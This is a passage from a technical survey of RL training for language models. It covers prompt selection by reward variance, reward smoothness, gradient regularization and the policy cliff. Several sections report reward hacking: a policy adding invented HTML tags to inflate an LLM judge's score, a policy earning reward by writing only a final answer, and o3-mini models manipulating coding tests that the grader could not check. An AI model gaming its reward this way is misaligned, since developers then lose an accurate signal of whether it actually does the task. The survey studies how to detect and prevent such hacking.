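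Combining ThinkPrior with dynamic sampling saved about 875 outputs per run, or 10.6%. The initial estimates required 4,000 outputs from the smaller model. If the compute per output is proportional to model size, the savings offset the compute used for these estimates after about two runs on the same prompts.

The small model's results can also be a poor guide to which prompts are difficult for the policy. Of the 76 prompts most likely to give mixed groups, the small model had solved 21 either every time or never, so those 21 started with scores near zero. ThinkPrior can correct such scores only slowly because it gets new evidence about a prompt only when it chooses that prompt. Even so, the policy had trained on 69 of the 76 by step 30.

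### Predicting which prompts will become useful

Two prompts with the same success rate today can have different futures. Aperture, the method that Ellison and colleagues propose, uses a short trial run to tell them apart:

1. Train a copy of the policy on 512 random prompts for six epochs.
2. Sample four outputs for every prompt from both the original policy and the trained copy, and estimate the two success rates.
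3. Multiply the chance of a mixed group at the later success rate by the fall in the chance that every output fails.
4. Draw prompts from a distribution that gives 75% of its weight to high scores and spreads the other 25% evenly.

With groups of eight, a prompt whose success rate rises from 5% to 20% scores 0.41. One that rises from 55% to 92% scores only 0.001, because its groups were almost never all wrong and most will soon be all correct. A prompt whose success rate falls scores zero.

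Aperture raised the share of mixed groups for Qwen3-1.7B from 45.8% to 60.7%, and accuracy from 37.7% to 39.5%. For Qwen3-4B, accuracy rose from 48.1% to 49.7%. The trial run and the two rounds of sampling generated 14.7% as many outputs as the main run. Even counting these outputs, the models needed roughly 15% to 25% fewer outputs to match the best accuracy of training on random prompts. Combining Aperture with dynamic sampling gave the highest accuracy, 40.1% for Qwen3-1.7B and 50.2% for Qwen3-4B, and needed fewer resampled groups than dynamic sampling alone.

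Ellison and colleagues also tested whether Aperture adds information beyond the current success rate. They split the third of the prompts with the lowest initial success rates into halves with matching rates but different Aperture scores. Qwen3-1.7B reached 40.1% accuracy when trained on the high-scoring half and 32.8% when trained on the low-scoring half, a difference that current reward variance couldn't have predicted.

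The scores are less useful for a different model or task. Using scores from the 1.7-billion-parameter model to choose prompts gave the 4-billion-parameter model most of the usual gain. But scores from mathematics training hardly helped on logic puzzles, and choosing well there would have required a separate trial run on a different set of prompts.

### Sampling in proportion to variance

*MMR1* introduces *variance-aware sampling* for models that read both images and text. The method scores each prompt by combining its reward variance, p(1 − p), with the diversity of the policy's outputs. It draws half of each batch in proportion to these scores and the other half at random. The main experiments weighted variance at 0.8 and diversity at 0.2, and updated the scores every 35 steps using 32 new outputs per prompt.

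Each of these updates requires 480,000 outputs for about 15,000 prompts. Training for 35 steps on 512 prompts per step, with eight outputs per prompt, would require only about 143,000 in total.

Qwen2.5-VL-3B averaged 52.9% accuracy on five benchmarks with variance-aware sampling and 51.8% with ordinary GRPO. The gain may not be reliable, because accuracy in tests of other settings ranged from 50.9% to 52.3%, and many of those results were no higher than 51.8%. Drawing the whole batch by score did no better than drawing half of it that way.

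### Reward variance and reasoning collapse in agents

In agents that act over several turns, low reward variance may also make reasoning less specific to the task. Wang and colleagues describe a failure they call *template collapse*, in which an agent's reasoning still varies between attempts but no longer depends on the situation. Entropy, the usual measure of variety in a policy's outputs, can stay high while this happens.

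To detect it, they calculate the probability the policy assigns to each piece of reasoning under every prompt in the batch. Reasoning that is specific to its prompt should be most probable under that prompt. With 64 prompts, completely generic reasoning would be most probable under its own prompt only 1.6% of the time. Across training runs, the best measure of this kind correlated with task success at 0.39, while the correlations for entropy were between −0.14 and −0.11.

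Wang and colleagues then sorted prompts into six groups by reward variance and measured the gradient in each. The part from the rewards grew with reward variance, while the part from the KL penalty and an entropy bonus stayed about the same. The penalty and bonus don't depend on whether the agent solves the task, so when the reward signal is weak, they can push the policy towards reasoning that ignores the situation.

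To address this, they sample outputs for every prompt, rank the prompts by reward variance and keep the top ones until they account for 90% of the batch's total variance. If eight prompts have variances of 4, 3, 2, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0 and 0, the filter keeps the first three. In the Sokoban tests, filtering made each step 26% to 41% faster because fewer outputs went into the update, though it doesn't reduce the number of outputs generated.

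The table shows the change in peak success rate, in percentage points, for Qwen2.5-3B. FrozenLake is a navigation task on slippery ground, MetaMathQA is a set of math questions, and in Countdown the model must write an arithmetic expression that equals a target number.

| Algorithm | Sokoban | FrozenLake | MetaMathQA | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | +16.0 | +10.9 | +0.6 | 0.0 |
| DAPO | +5.1 | +2.1 | +2.8 | +1.6 |
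| GRPO | +9.0 | −3.0 | +1.2 | +2.2 |
| Dr. GRPO | −0.4 | +0.6 | +1.4 | +1.4 |

Small differences in these results may be due to chance. Without filtering, the success rate on Sokoban was 12.9% in one comparison and 15.6% in another that used the same model, number of prompts and group size.

In a more direct test, four agents trained on Sokoban, each using only one quarter of the prompts at every step, ranked by reward variance. The agents trained on the two highest-variance quarters reached 21.1% and 19.5%, while the other two reached 10.7% and 11.0%. The agents' reasoning also became less specific as variance fell.

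Reward variance is a poor guide to choosing prompts when it comes from noise. Prompts with almost no reward variance still produced a substantial gradient from the rewards, but it carried almost no useful signal. Dividing by the standard deviation would produce this effect, because it scales up tiny random differences. Wang and colleagues also tried keeping every prompt but only its highest- and lowest-scoring outputs, which increases variance artificially. This reached 16.8% on Sokoban, compared with 23.6% for filtering prompts, and made the agent's reasoning much less specific than it was with no filtering.

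The environment can add noise too. In FrozenLake, filtering helped when up to half of the agent's moves had random results, but the advantage disappeared when 80% or more did. At that level of randomness, the agent gets varied rewards whatever it does.

When all prompts have similar variance, the filter discards data almost at random. Before using it, a developer can check how much the variances differ by dividing their standard deviation by their mean. This ratio was above 1.1 in two Sokoban settings where filtering helped and 0.33 in a FrozenLake setting where it hurt.

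### Getting a signal from zero-variance groups

Other methods keep zero-variance groups and add a training signal to them. The simplest would give every output in an all-wrong group the same negative advantage. If the policy can never solve the prompt, the gradient from this penalty averages to zero and adds only noise, for the same reason that subtracting a constant baseline doesn't change the expected gradient. If the policy occasionally succeeds, the penalty pushes it towards success on average, but only weakly compared with the noise.

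Entropy and confidence methods instead vary the advantages according to how uncertain the policy was. For example, a confident wrong answer could get a larger penalty than a hesitant one. The policy then has a difference to learn from, but that difference reflects confidence rather than correctness, so it carries the same risk as any auxiliary reward that determines the update when every output fails.

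A teacher model can provide information about the task itself, as in *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ZPPO; Lee, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which puts the teacher's solution in the prompt. When the policy fails a question more than half the time, ZPPO creates up to two new versions of it. One adds a correct solution from the teacher and a wrong one from the policy, unlabeled and in random order. The other lists the policy's wrong answers and reasoning, labeled as wrong. The policy then answers the new prompts, and its rewards enter the update as usual. Hard questions also go into a replay buffer, which brings them back until the policy succeeds at least half the time or the buffer runs out of space.

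The update uses only text that the policy wrote. Training directly on the teacher's solution would break the policy gradient's assumption that the outputs come from the policy's own distribution.

Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 models with a 27-billion-parameter teacher. The table shows average scores on 16 benchmarks with images, where the models saw only the original questions.

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | GRPO with replay buffer | ZPPO |
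|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 41.0 | 43.8 | 45.5 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 56.8 | 58.7 | 59.2 | 62.0 |

Lee and colleagues found that ZPPO helped larger models less. Training with ZPPO raised the smallest model's score by 9.3 points, but raised the score of a model with 9 billion parameters by only 2.8. The method also takes extra work because the teacher must solve the hard questions and shorten every solution that goes into a prompt.

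Without a teacher, a developer can add easier versions of the task. Prakash and Buvanesh did this to train a policy on a task it had never solved. The easier problems gave mixed groups, and what the policy learned from them eventually carried over to the hard ones.

### Does an easy and a hard prompt beat high variance?

Pang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Variance*, argue against selecting prompts by variance. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on just two prompts, one it solved about seven times in eight and one it solved about once in eight. Group normalization gives large positive advantages to rare successes on the hard prompt and large negative advantages to rare failures on the easy one. They expected these large advantages to show the policy clearly what to do and what to avoid.

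The comparison changed both the prompts and the algorithm. The high-variance pair used GRPO, while the easy–hard pair used Weighted GRPO. The next table separates the two changes and reports the chance that at least one of eight attempts is correct. AMC23 is another set of competition problems.

| Training prompts | Algorithm | AIME 2025 | AMC23 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 21.5% | 75.0% | 82.6% |
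| Two with the highest variance | GRPO | 16.8% | 77.9% | 88.4% |
| One easy and one hard | GRPO | 16.3% | 80.6% | 86.5% |
| One easy and one hard | Weighted GRPO | 22.2% | 81.3% | 89.9% |
| 1,209 prompts | GRPO | 25.2% | 82.9% | 87.9% |

With GRPO, the easy–hard pair did better than the other pair on one benchmark and worse on two. On AIME 2025, training on either pair made the model worse.

The effect of Weighted GRPO is also hard to explain. It assigns a reward of 1 to a correct answer and −100 to a wrong one, but group normalization then cancels the size of the penalty when a group has only two different rewards. The cancellation is inexact only because a constant of 0.000001 is added to the divisor, and this has a negligible effect in any mixed group. The 5.9-point gap on AIME 2025 must therefore have another cause, such as random variation or another difference between the implementations.

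Some evidence supports the easy–hard approach. Models trained with Weighted GRPO on three other easy–hard pairs scored 23.3% to 27.7% on AIME 2025, while models trained with GRPO on three high-variance pairs scored 16.2% to 17.1%. But the hard prompts came from AIME 2025 itself, so they may have been better preparation for that test.

Pang and colleagues took their high-variance prompts from earlier work that measured how much each prompt's accuracy changed over a training run, not the variance of its rewards. A prompt that the policy solves half the time throughout training has the highest possible reward variance but no variance by this measure, because its accuracy doesn't change. The result is therefore weak evidence about methods that select prompts by p(1 − p).

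Medium-difficulty prompts work best when the training set is larger. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs*, Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters improved most when trained on medium prompts, less on easy ones and least on prompts they had failed in all eight initial attempts. Training on easy and medium prompts together worked better than training on the full dataset.

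The same paper also reports training on single prompts, ten from each level of difficulty. Easy and medium prompts usually preserved or improved accuracy on other problems. Some hard prompts helped, but others made the model much worse. In one case, the policy earned a reward on a geometry problem by writing only the final answer. When successes are rare, a lucky guess can dominate what the policy learns, so a developer should read those successes before training on only a few hard prompts. These results don't directly contradict the easy–hard approach, whose hard prompts were solvable about once in eight attempts.

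### Side effects of selecting prompts

Prompt selection changes the effect of the KL penalty. On a zero-variance prompt, a KL penalty in the loss is the main influence on the policy and pulls it back towards the reference model. Dynamic sampling discards these prompts, which removes that pull. The policy may therefore move further from the reference model at the same penalty coefficient.

Selection also gives the policy less practice on prompts it has nearly solved. They can still be useful because, at a success rate of 95%, a third of groups of eight are mixed. The measured loss of accuracy is small so far. On problems that Qwen3-1.7B already solved at least 80% of the time, its accuracy was 73.9% with Aperture and 74.2% with random prompts. Drawing some prompts at random limits the risk. When Ellison and colleagues removed Aperture's random share, the proportion of mixed groups rose from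 60.7% to 63.1%, but accuracy fell from 39.5% to 38.9%.

The set of useful prompts also changes as the policy improves. Aperture's original scores had a correlation of 0.84 with recalculated ones a quarter of the way through training, and 0.61 at the end. With ThinkPrior and a pool of 1,200 prompts, the share of zero-variance groups was 12% over the first 10 steps but 40% over the first 200.

Old results can make a solved prompt look useful for too long. Suppose ThinkPrior's counts for a prompt start at two successes and two failures. The policy then solves the prompt in 8 of 16 attempts and, later, in 16 of 16. The counts are then 26 successes and 10 failures, which gives an expected 90% chance of a mixed group, although the policy may now solve the prompt every time. Giving older results less weight, as SPO does for its baseline, would correct the estimate sooner.

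A developer can track these changes by logging all-wrong and all-correct groups separately. If all-correct groups become more common, the pool needs harder prompts. If most groups are all wrong, the pool needs easier prompts, or the policy needs a supervised warm-up.

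## Checking how sharply the reward changes between similar outputs

Equally good outputs for the same prompt can get different rewards, because the score may depend on wording or layout. A *smooth* reward gives similar scores to outputs with similar meanings. If a trivial change in form can raise the score a lot, the policy may learn to make that change instead of learning the task.

### Why distance between texts is hard to define

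The usual definition of smoothness is the *Lipschitz condition*, which limits how fast the score can change with distance:

|r(a) − r(b)| ≤ L · distance(a, b)

For text, the hard part is choosing how to measure distance. Counting changed characters puts "x = 3" next to "x = −3", although at most one is correct, and puts a proof far from its paraphrase. Distances between a language model's internal representations reflect meaning better, but they too can be tiny between a correct solution and a near copy with one error. Checking only that the reward is continuous doesn't help either. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, points out that a model with a fixed vocabulary and maximum length can write only finitely many texts, and every function on a finite set is continuous.

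An edit that keeps an answer's meaning may still deserve a slightly different score, as when wrapping the answer in quotation marks worsens its style. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) therefore usually make the same kind of change to both outputs in a pair and check whether the reward model still ranks the same one higher.

### How scorers react to rewording

Wu and colleagues applied 28 changes to RewardBench, including paraphrases, typos and extra spaces. In its mathematics pairs, every correct solution puts the final answer in a box and every wrong one puts it under a heading. Swapping the two formats cut one leading reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. Some changes left the rankings almost intact but shifted the raw scores drastically, so a ranking test can miss problems that affect training.

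They also trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. Its loss is

(r(y) − s)² + α(r(y) − r(y′))²

where s is the human rating, y′ is a paraphrase of y and α = 10. The table shows accuracy before and after the changes.

| Category | Standard, original text | Standard, changed text | Paraphrase-trained, original text | Paraphrase-trained, changed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
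| Hard chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The second term in the loss made the reward model more consistent, even under changes it hadn't trained on, but lowered its accuracy on the original text. Using the paraphrase-trained reward model to pick the best of 64 outputs, or to select outputs for supervised fine-tuning, led to better results than using the other reward model, winning up to 59% of comparisons. Wu and colleagues didn't test the paraphrase-trained model with policy gradient training.

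Language models acting as judges have similar problems. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) tested four judges with about ten examples per test. On student essays graded from 1 to 6, the judges averaged 60% accuracy after paraphrasing and between 35% and 53% after changes to spacing or indentation. But their accuracy was only 38% on unchanged duplicates, so the layout may not have caused the errors. *JudgeSense* (2026) warns that a judge can give different verdicts on an identical prompt, which can be mistaken for sensitivity to a change in the prompt.

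Other studies reword the judge's instructions or the task description. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), rewording the instruction changed some vision–language models' verdicts between "success" and "failure" on more than half of the recorded behaviors. Models trained specifically as reward models were much more consistent. A policy can't exploit this sensitivity directly, because it writes the output and not the instructions. Sensitivity to the output's wording is therefore more dangerous.

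### Two kinds of flatness

Researchers use "flat" for two different situations. A flat reward landscape at the start of training is a problem because it means low reward variance, and so almost no gradient. A *flat maximum* at the end of training means that small changes to the policy barely lower its reward, which is desirable if the reward is right.

Reward variance also gives an approximate measure of the second kind. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, consider every policy within a small KL divergence ρ of the trained one, as a stand-in for whatever later fine-tuning might produce. The lowest expected reward among these policies is approximately

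V − √(2ρ · reward variance)

where V is the trained policy's mean reward. Sabbaghi and colleagues study only this possible loss, but the same calculation puts the highest expected reward at about V plus the square root. With ρ = 0.01, a policy that succeeds half the time could gain or lose about 7 percentage points, and one that succeeds 95% of the time about 3. Low variance therefore leaves little to gain at the start and little to lose at the end. Flatness, like low variance, is informative only alongside the mean reward.

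The FRPO method gives more weight to low-reward outputs during training. After training on mathematics and then fine-tuning on code, models trained with FRPO kept 22% higher accuracy on the MATH dataset than models trained with GRPO.

### From a flat maximum to fewer reward errors

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that reward hacking often takes a policy to a sharp maximum of the proxy reward. Their theory treats an output as a point in a continuous space, which the policy draws from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. The argument has three steps:

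1. Changing the policy's parameters moves the center of the distribution. At a flat maximum, small moves barely lower the expected reward, so the reward can't be steep near the center.
2. If the proxy reward is also smooth, two outputs within a distance δ can differ in score by more than K only if at least one lies far from the center. The policy rarely samples such a *sharp pair*.
3. If the ground truth reward satisfies the Lipschitz condition, it differs by at most Lδ between outputs that close together. When K is larger than Lδ, the proxy's margin for every sharp pair must be wrong.

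These wrong margins raise the reward model's Bradley–Terry loss above the loss of the ground truth reward by at least

2(σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² · P(sharp pair)

Suppose K is 2 and Lδ is 0.2. For a sharp pair, the reward model gives one output at least an 88% chance of winning, although the true chance is at most 55%. The excess loss is at least 0.022 if 10% of the policy's pairs are sharp, and at least 0.0022 if 1% are.

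The formula gives only a minimum for the excess loss. A flat maximum lowers that minimum, but the reward model can still be wrong in ways that don't involve sharp pairs.

### Penalizing the gradient norm

*Gradient regularization* steers training towards flat regions by maximizing

V − γ‖∇V‖²

where V is the expected proxy reward, ‖∇V‖ is the length of its gradient (the *gradient norm*) and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Differentiating the penalty exactly would require second derivatives, so Ackermann and colleagues estimate its effect from two ordinary gradients:

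1. Compute the gradient g₁ of the loss, which is the negative of the expected reward.
2. Move the parameters by ε · g₁, slightly towards lower reward, and compute a second gradient g₂ from the same outputs.
3. Restore the parameters and update them using g₁ + γ(g₂ − g₁)/ε.

They set ε to 0.001. In the mathematics experiments, γ was also 0.001, so, apart from clipping, the formula reduces to g₂, the gradient at a slightly worse point. This is close to *sharpness-aware minimization* (SAM), an older method that takes a step of fixed length before computing the second gradient.

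Suppose the reward's slope is 10 at the policy's current position but 9 slightly downhill, as at the foot of a narrow peak. With these settings, the penalty shrinks the update from 10 to 9. If the slope were constant, the update would stay at 10. The penalty therefore slows a policy that is starting to climb a narrow peak. Near the top, where the slope flattens, the penalty speeds up the climb, so it is better suited to avoiding sharp peaks than to escaping them.

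The slope can also steepen while a policy learns a genuine skill, because a rare correct output gets a larger gradient as it becomes more common. A penalty that is too strong can therefore slow useful learning. In single runs on a summarization task, the win rate was 48.7% with γ = 0.0003, 58.4% with 0.001 and 47.6% with 0.01.

The method adds little computation because it reuses the sampled outputs. In the experiments on MATH, generating outputs took 7.4 seconds per step, and gradient regularization lengthened the update from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds.

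### Reference resets and summarization

*Reference resets* may produce a similar effect indirectly. Every few hundred steps, training replaces the reference model in the KL penalty with a copy of the current policy. Ackermann and colleagues tested resets on summaries of Reddit posts, using a public reward model as the ground truth. The table shows how often that reward model preferred the policy's summary to the reference summary.

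| Model | Supervised model | GRPO with a fixed reference | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resetting the reference also weakens the KL penalty. If training fully converged each time, i rounds would give the same optimal policy as a fixed reference with a KL coefficient i times smaller. But for Pythia-1B, no fixed coefficient matched the resets, and neither did one that shrank on the same schedule, so a weaker penalty can't be the whole explanation.

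After each reset, the gradient norm jumped and the reward rose quickly. Once the reward had levelled off, the gradient norm, the reward model's loss on the policy's current outputs, and sharpness all fell. Sharpness here is the largest drop in reward among 32 random changes to the parameters. This fits the theory, but the fact that these quantities fell together during one run doesn't show that flatness made the reward model more accurate.

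Explicit gradient regularization did better than resets on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, it won 59.2% of comparisons, against 52.8% for a KL penalty, 49.2% for resets and 44.2% for no regularization. With smaller models, the differences were only a few percentage points. GPT-4.1 Nano labelled the preference data and also judged the results, so the evaluation would not detect any bias that the reward model learned from those labels.

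### Mathematics with rules and with a judge

Ackermann and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, scoring correctness with either an automatic check or a small language model as judge. The judge, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, was given the correct solution and returned a score from 1 to 5. The next table shows true accuracy on the test set.

| Training | Rules, 0.5B model | Rules, 1.5B model | Judge, 0.5B model | Judge, 1.5B model |
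|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularization | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without regularization, the judge's score climbed while true accuracy peaked early. The 0.5-billion-parameter policy had learned to add excessive brackets and invented HTML tags, which raised the score even though the judge was given the correct solution. The gradient norm rose as this reward hacking began.

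With rule-based rewards, the policy could earn up to 2 points for correctness and 3 for formatting. Gradient regularization made the formatting slightly worse but produced more correct answers, so here it partly compensated for the poorly chosen weights.

On the harder MATH dataset, gradient regularization reached 57.6%, compared with 54.8% without regularization. For the hardest fifth of the question categories, accuracy without regularization rose from 11.7% to 15.2% in 250 steps, then slipped to 14.3% by step 1,000. With gradient regularization, it rose to 15.4% and then 16.2%.

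The comparison with the KL penalty is weaker in these experiments because Ackermann and colleagues didn't tune the penalty's coefficient for mathematics. They also used a higher learning rate for gradient regularization, which had worked better for that method.

### Where flatness gives no protection

Language models output discrete tokens, so the Gaussian theory doesn't apply to them directly. The assumption of a smooth ground truth reward is also doubtful in mathematics, where one wrong sign can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. A good reward has to change sharply between those two answers if the distance measure treats them as close.

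A wrong maximum can also be flat. A reward model may score long answers higher across a very wide range of texts, so that no small change to the policy would lower the policy's reward much. The models that learned to write only a guess when brevity earned half the reward may also have reached a flat maximum. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that in such cases a low gradient norm would be misleading and gradient regularization could encourage reward hacking, though they didn't see this happen in their experiments.

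Work on image generators supports the link between sharpness and reward hacking. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) reduces hacking by taking gradients from a flattened version of the reward, but it tests this mainly with proxy rewards, plus a small human study.

Flat maxima may also help keep outputs diverse. In *Flat-RLVR*, Kim, Lee and Yoon (2026) combine SAM with GRPO and two of its variants. They report that more problems are solved in at least one of 256 attempts, with no loss of single-attempt accuracy. Their theory is that the model concentrates more slowly on the most common correct solutions, but this assumes that the flattening effect outweighs the terms their approximation leaves out.

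### The policy cliff

A policy can also change sharply when the reward function changes. Xu proves that if several actions tie for best, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can switch the optimal policy from one of those actions to another, a jump known as the *policy cliff*. If the best action stays unique under small changes to the reward, the optimal policy changes continuously.

Suppose a prompt has two outputs, A and B. A always earns 1, while B earns 0.999 under one reward function and 1.001 under another. The table shows the probability of A under each reward function, starting from 50%. The last two rows use a separate logit for each output, exact gradients and a learning rate of 1.

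| Policy | B earns 0.999 | B earns 1.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, no regularization | 100% | 0% |
| Optimal, entropy bonus with α = 0.1 | 50.25% | 49.75% |
| Optimal, entropy bonus with α = 0.0001 | 99.995% | 0.005% |
| After 1,000 steps, no division by the standard deviation | 62% | 38% |
| After 3 steps, with division by the standard deviation | 93% | 7% |

The best achievable reward changes by only 0.001, so a developer watching the reward would notice almost no change. The switch matters if A and B differ in a way the reward ignores. For example, A might contain honest reasoning, while B might contain a justification invented after guessing the answer.

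An entropy bonus of α times the policy's entropy removes the jump by making each output's probability proportional to e^(r/α), where r is the output's reward. For a single choice like this one, Xu's bound says that changing every reward by at most d moves the policy by at most d/(2α) in total variation distance. With α = 0.1, the change of 0.002 in B's reward can move at most 1% of the probability, and it actually moves 0.5%. With a tiny α, the policy still changes continuously, but so steeply that in practice it still jumps.

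The drawback of this stability is that the policy chooses the better output less reliably. With α = 0.1, an output that is better by 0.1 gets a probability of only 73%. A KL penalty smooths the policy in the same way, but when rewards tie, the outputs keep their reference probabilities instead of becoming equally likely.

Xu's theorem concerns optimal policies, which finite training may never reach. Without division by the standard deviation, a margin of 0.001 produces such a small gradient that the two policies are still far from their opposite optima after 1,000 steps. GRPO does divide by the standard deviation, which scales the margin up and removes this protection. In real training, sampling noise and errors in the scores could also determine which of two nearly tied outputs the policy learns to favor.

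Xu connects the theory to existing cases of reward hacking, such as OpenAI o3-mini models that learned to manipulate coding tests when the grader couldn't detect it. A stronger grader that penalized the manipulation prevented it. But the penalty greatly changed the reward for cheating, so the case is a better example of an incomplete reward than of a tiny change with a large effect.

### Rewording tests, gradient norms and held-out judges

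A rewording test, like a measurement of reward variance, should use outputs from the current policy. A developer can write several versions of each output, keeping the meaning but changing the wording, the layout and the way the final answer appears. Scoring each version more than once separates the scorer's noise from the effect of rewording.

The result is easiest to interpret next to the reward variance. If a prompt's reward variance is 0.25 and rewording alone produces a variance of 0.15, as much as 60% of the apparent signal may come from wording. The test also needs versions with a real error, since a scorer that gives everything the same mark would pass a test of consistency alone. Dev and colleagues include such versions, and on one safety benchmark their judges gave the right verdict on only half of them.

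If an LLM judge's verdict depends on how its instructions are worded, averaging over several wordings can help. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that selective averaging gives 86% of the robustness of full averaging, with about twice the compute of a single call. Full averaging takes five times the compute.

The gradient norm requires no extra sampling, but the developer should log it before clipping. Its level depends on the reward scale, the batch size and any normalization, so a value from another run doesn't show what is normal for this one. A jump just after a reference reset is expected. If the norm keeps rising while the training reward climbs, the developer has reason to read the latest outputs. A fall is reassuring only if the mean reward is high, because zero-variance groups also produce small gradients.

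The most direct check is a *held-out judge*, a scorer that training never uses. It should score outputs on a fixed set of prompts every few hundred steps and differ from the training scorer in more than its instructions. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the output format alone can shift a judge's scores, but the underlying judgment may be the same. A judge from another model family, or an exact check where one exists, is more likely to catch outputs that exploit flaws in the training scorer. If the training reward keeps rising while the held-out score stalls or falls, the developer should stop the run and compare recent outputs with those from the last checkpoint where both scores were improving.
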